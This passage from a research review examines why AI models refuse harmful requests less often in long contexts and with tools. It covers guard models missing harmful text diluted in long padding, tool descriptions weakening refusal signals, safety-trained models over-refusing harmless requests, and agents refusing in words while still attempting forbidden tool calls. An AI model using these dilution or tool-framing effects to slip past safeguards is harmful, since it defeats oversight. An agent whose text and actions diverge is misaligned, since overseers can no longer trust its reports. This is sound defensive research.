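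Extra safety training also helped, but it had a major drawback. Fu and colleagues compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, with two versions that other researchers had trained to be safer.

| Model | Safe, aim stated | Safe, aim inferred | False refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 100% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

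The two safer versions would have scored the same on a test with only stated requests. STAR-1 increased false refusals nearly as much as SafePATH did, but its gain on inferred aims was less than half as large. Some of the gain may reflect a general readiness to refuse, since a model that refuses two in five harmless requests will probably refuse some harmful ones without understanding them. XSTest can't show whether this happened because its requests are short and complete. A better check would measure how often each version refuses the harmless requests that Fu and colleagues divided into pieces.

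### Dilution as an explanation

One proposed reason for these failures is context dilution. As a prompt grows, the harmful part becomes a smaller share of it and may have less influence on the response. Any attention the model gives to the extra text must come from the rest of the prompt. But *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) points out that this doesn't prove that attention to a particular safety-relevant passage falls, because adding text can change what the model attends to.

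The most direct test of dilution measured detection by guard models rather than refusals. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text. Across 15 set-ups, the share of harmful inputs that the guard models caught fell from 76% at about 250 words to 25% at about 32,000. As a control, they filled the same length by repeating the harmful passage, so that the proportion of harmful text didn't shrink. Detection then fell only from 85% to 68%.

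Repeating the harmful passage instead of adding harmless text therefore still produced about 18 points of the 51-point fall, which suggests that length matters by itself but dilution matters more. The control is imperfect because repetition also gives the guard model more chances to detect the passage. Still, the internal measurements are consistent with this interpretation. In the six guard models examined, adding harmless text reduced attention to the harmful passage to between a third and a fifth of its original level, but repeating the passage did not.

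Splitting a long text into sections and checking each one makes a harmful passage a larger share of what the guard model reads at once. Chen and colleagues found that this improved average performance by 22% across five benchmarks. Safety testers who use guard models as judges have the same problem, since a judge may miss a harmful paragraph in a long report even if it would have caught that paragraph in a short reply.

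### Repeating the request after tool use

An agent's prompt also grows as it uses tools, because each result is added to the conversation. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful requests about images, with and without tools for tasks such as zooming in and reading text. Every model had a higher rate of failing to refuse with tools than without them on all three benchmarks. The average rate rose from 32.3% to 38.0%, Claude Opus 4.7's from 20.8% to 25.5%, and GPT-5.4's from 14.6% to 16.8%.

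The researchers offer two pieces of evidence for dilution. First, among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures became more common as the number of tool calls increased. But the models chose how many calls to make, and a model that has decided to help may call several tools, while one that has decided to refuse has little reason to call any. The decision to help could therefore have led to the extra calls, rather than the calls leading to the failures.

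The second is an experiment in which researchers discarded the final answer from a model that had used tools, showed it the original question and image again, and asked for a new answer. They didn't add a warning or mention safety. This reduced the failure rate by an average of 7.6%. If that is a proportional reduction, it comes to about three percentage points, or half the increase from tool use. If it means percentage points, the failure rate fell by more than tool use had raised it.

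Dilution predicts this result, which also suggests a simple safeguard. But the researchers also switched off the tools before asking again and gave the model a second chance to answer, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of dilution. To do that, they would need to compare it with models that got a second chance without the repeated request, and with models that saw the request again but kept their tools.

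Another of their tests fits less well with dilution. They replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original image unchanged. The average failure rate was 34.2% with one version and 34.0% with the other. If dilution of the original image were the main problem, returning that image should have lowered the failure rate. The failure rate seems to depend more on using a tool than on what the tool returns.

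### Refusal with tools in view

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, found that refusal rates can fall before any tool results build up. They tested eight open-weight models on harmful AgentHarm tasks in five conditions. The table shows the refusal rates.

| Condition | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 92% | 73–100% |
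| Told to act as an agent, but with no tools | 94% | 81–99% |
| Tools visible, told to reply in words | 77% | 55–89% |
| The same, with general instructions to use tools | 69% | 40–85% |
| Told to carry out the task with tools | 53% | 10–79% |

Telling the models that they were agents made little difference to refusals. Showing them the tools lowered refusals in all eight models, even when the final instruction was to reply in words. No results had accumulated, so they can't explain this drop.

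Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell from the models' internal states that a request was harmful, both in chat and with tools. But with tools, a request had to register as considerably more harmful before the model refused it. Some of this difference may come from the measurement, because the researchers judged chat replies with a guard model and tool use by checking for the relevant tool calls. They also switched off reasoning where they could, and the results of Fu and colleagues suggest that reasoning might have restored some refusals.

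Tool descriptions make a prompt longer, so they could still dilute the request. *Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding harmless text of about the same length to an ordinary chat. It measured how well an internal refusal signal separated harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% as an agent.

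| Prompt | Separation |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0.93 |
| Chat with harmless text added | 0.92 |
| Agent with standard tool descriptions | 0.74 |
| Agent with the same descriptions in plain text | 0.89 |
| Agent with the standard format but nonsense words | 0.78 |

Adding length barely weakened the signal, but adding tool descriptions weakened it considerably. Most of this effect seems to come from the descriptions' structured, machine-readable format, because rewriting them as plain text largely restored the signal, while replacing their words with nonsense did not. Two other small models showed the same pattern. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate this format with taking action.

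A safeguard based on this finding first judges the request using plain-text descriptions, then lets the agent use the standard descriptions if the request seems safe. Across four models, it raised refusals of harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6%. A similar check that kept the standard format did less well, so the improvement didn't come only from adding a check.

### From short chats to agents

Models that refuse harmful requests at similar rates in short chats can differ widely when they act as agents. In tests by Rodríguez and colleagues, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b refused 97–100% of harmful requests in chat. When told to carry out the tasks with tools, they refused 30%, 54% and 79%, respectively.

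Agents can also refuse a harmful request in text but still attempt the forbidden tool call. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found that six frontier models sometimes did this, including in 219 cases even when the instructions stressed safety. Blocking the calls reduced information leaks but not the number of forbidden calls the models attempted.

The evidence that context lowers refusals is strongest for tools. They lowered refusals in every model that Takehi and colleagues and Rodríguez and colleagues tested, although the frontier models' refusal rates fell by only a few points. In chat, refusals fell most on average when the model had to infer the harmful aim. Longer contexts clearly weaken guard models but have had mixed effects on refusal, and random clutter has not consistently lowered it. Since an agent may face all four at once, a tester who wants to know why it complied has to add them one at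 a time to the same request, and check what the agent did as well as what it wrote.
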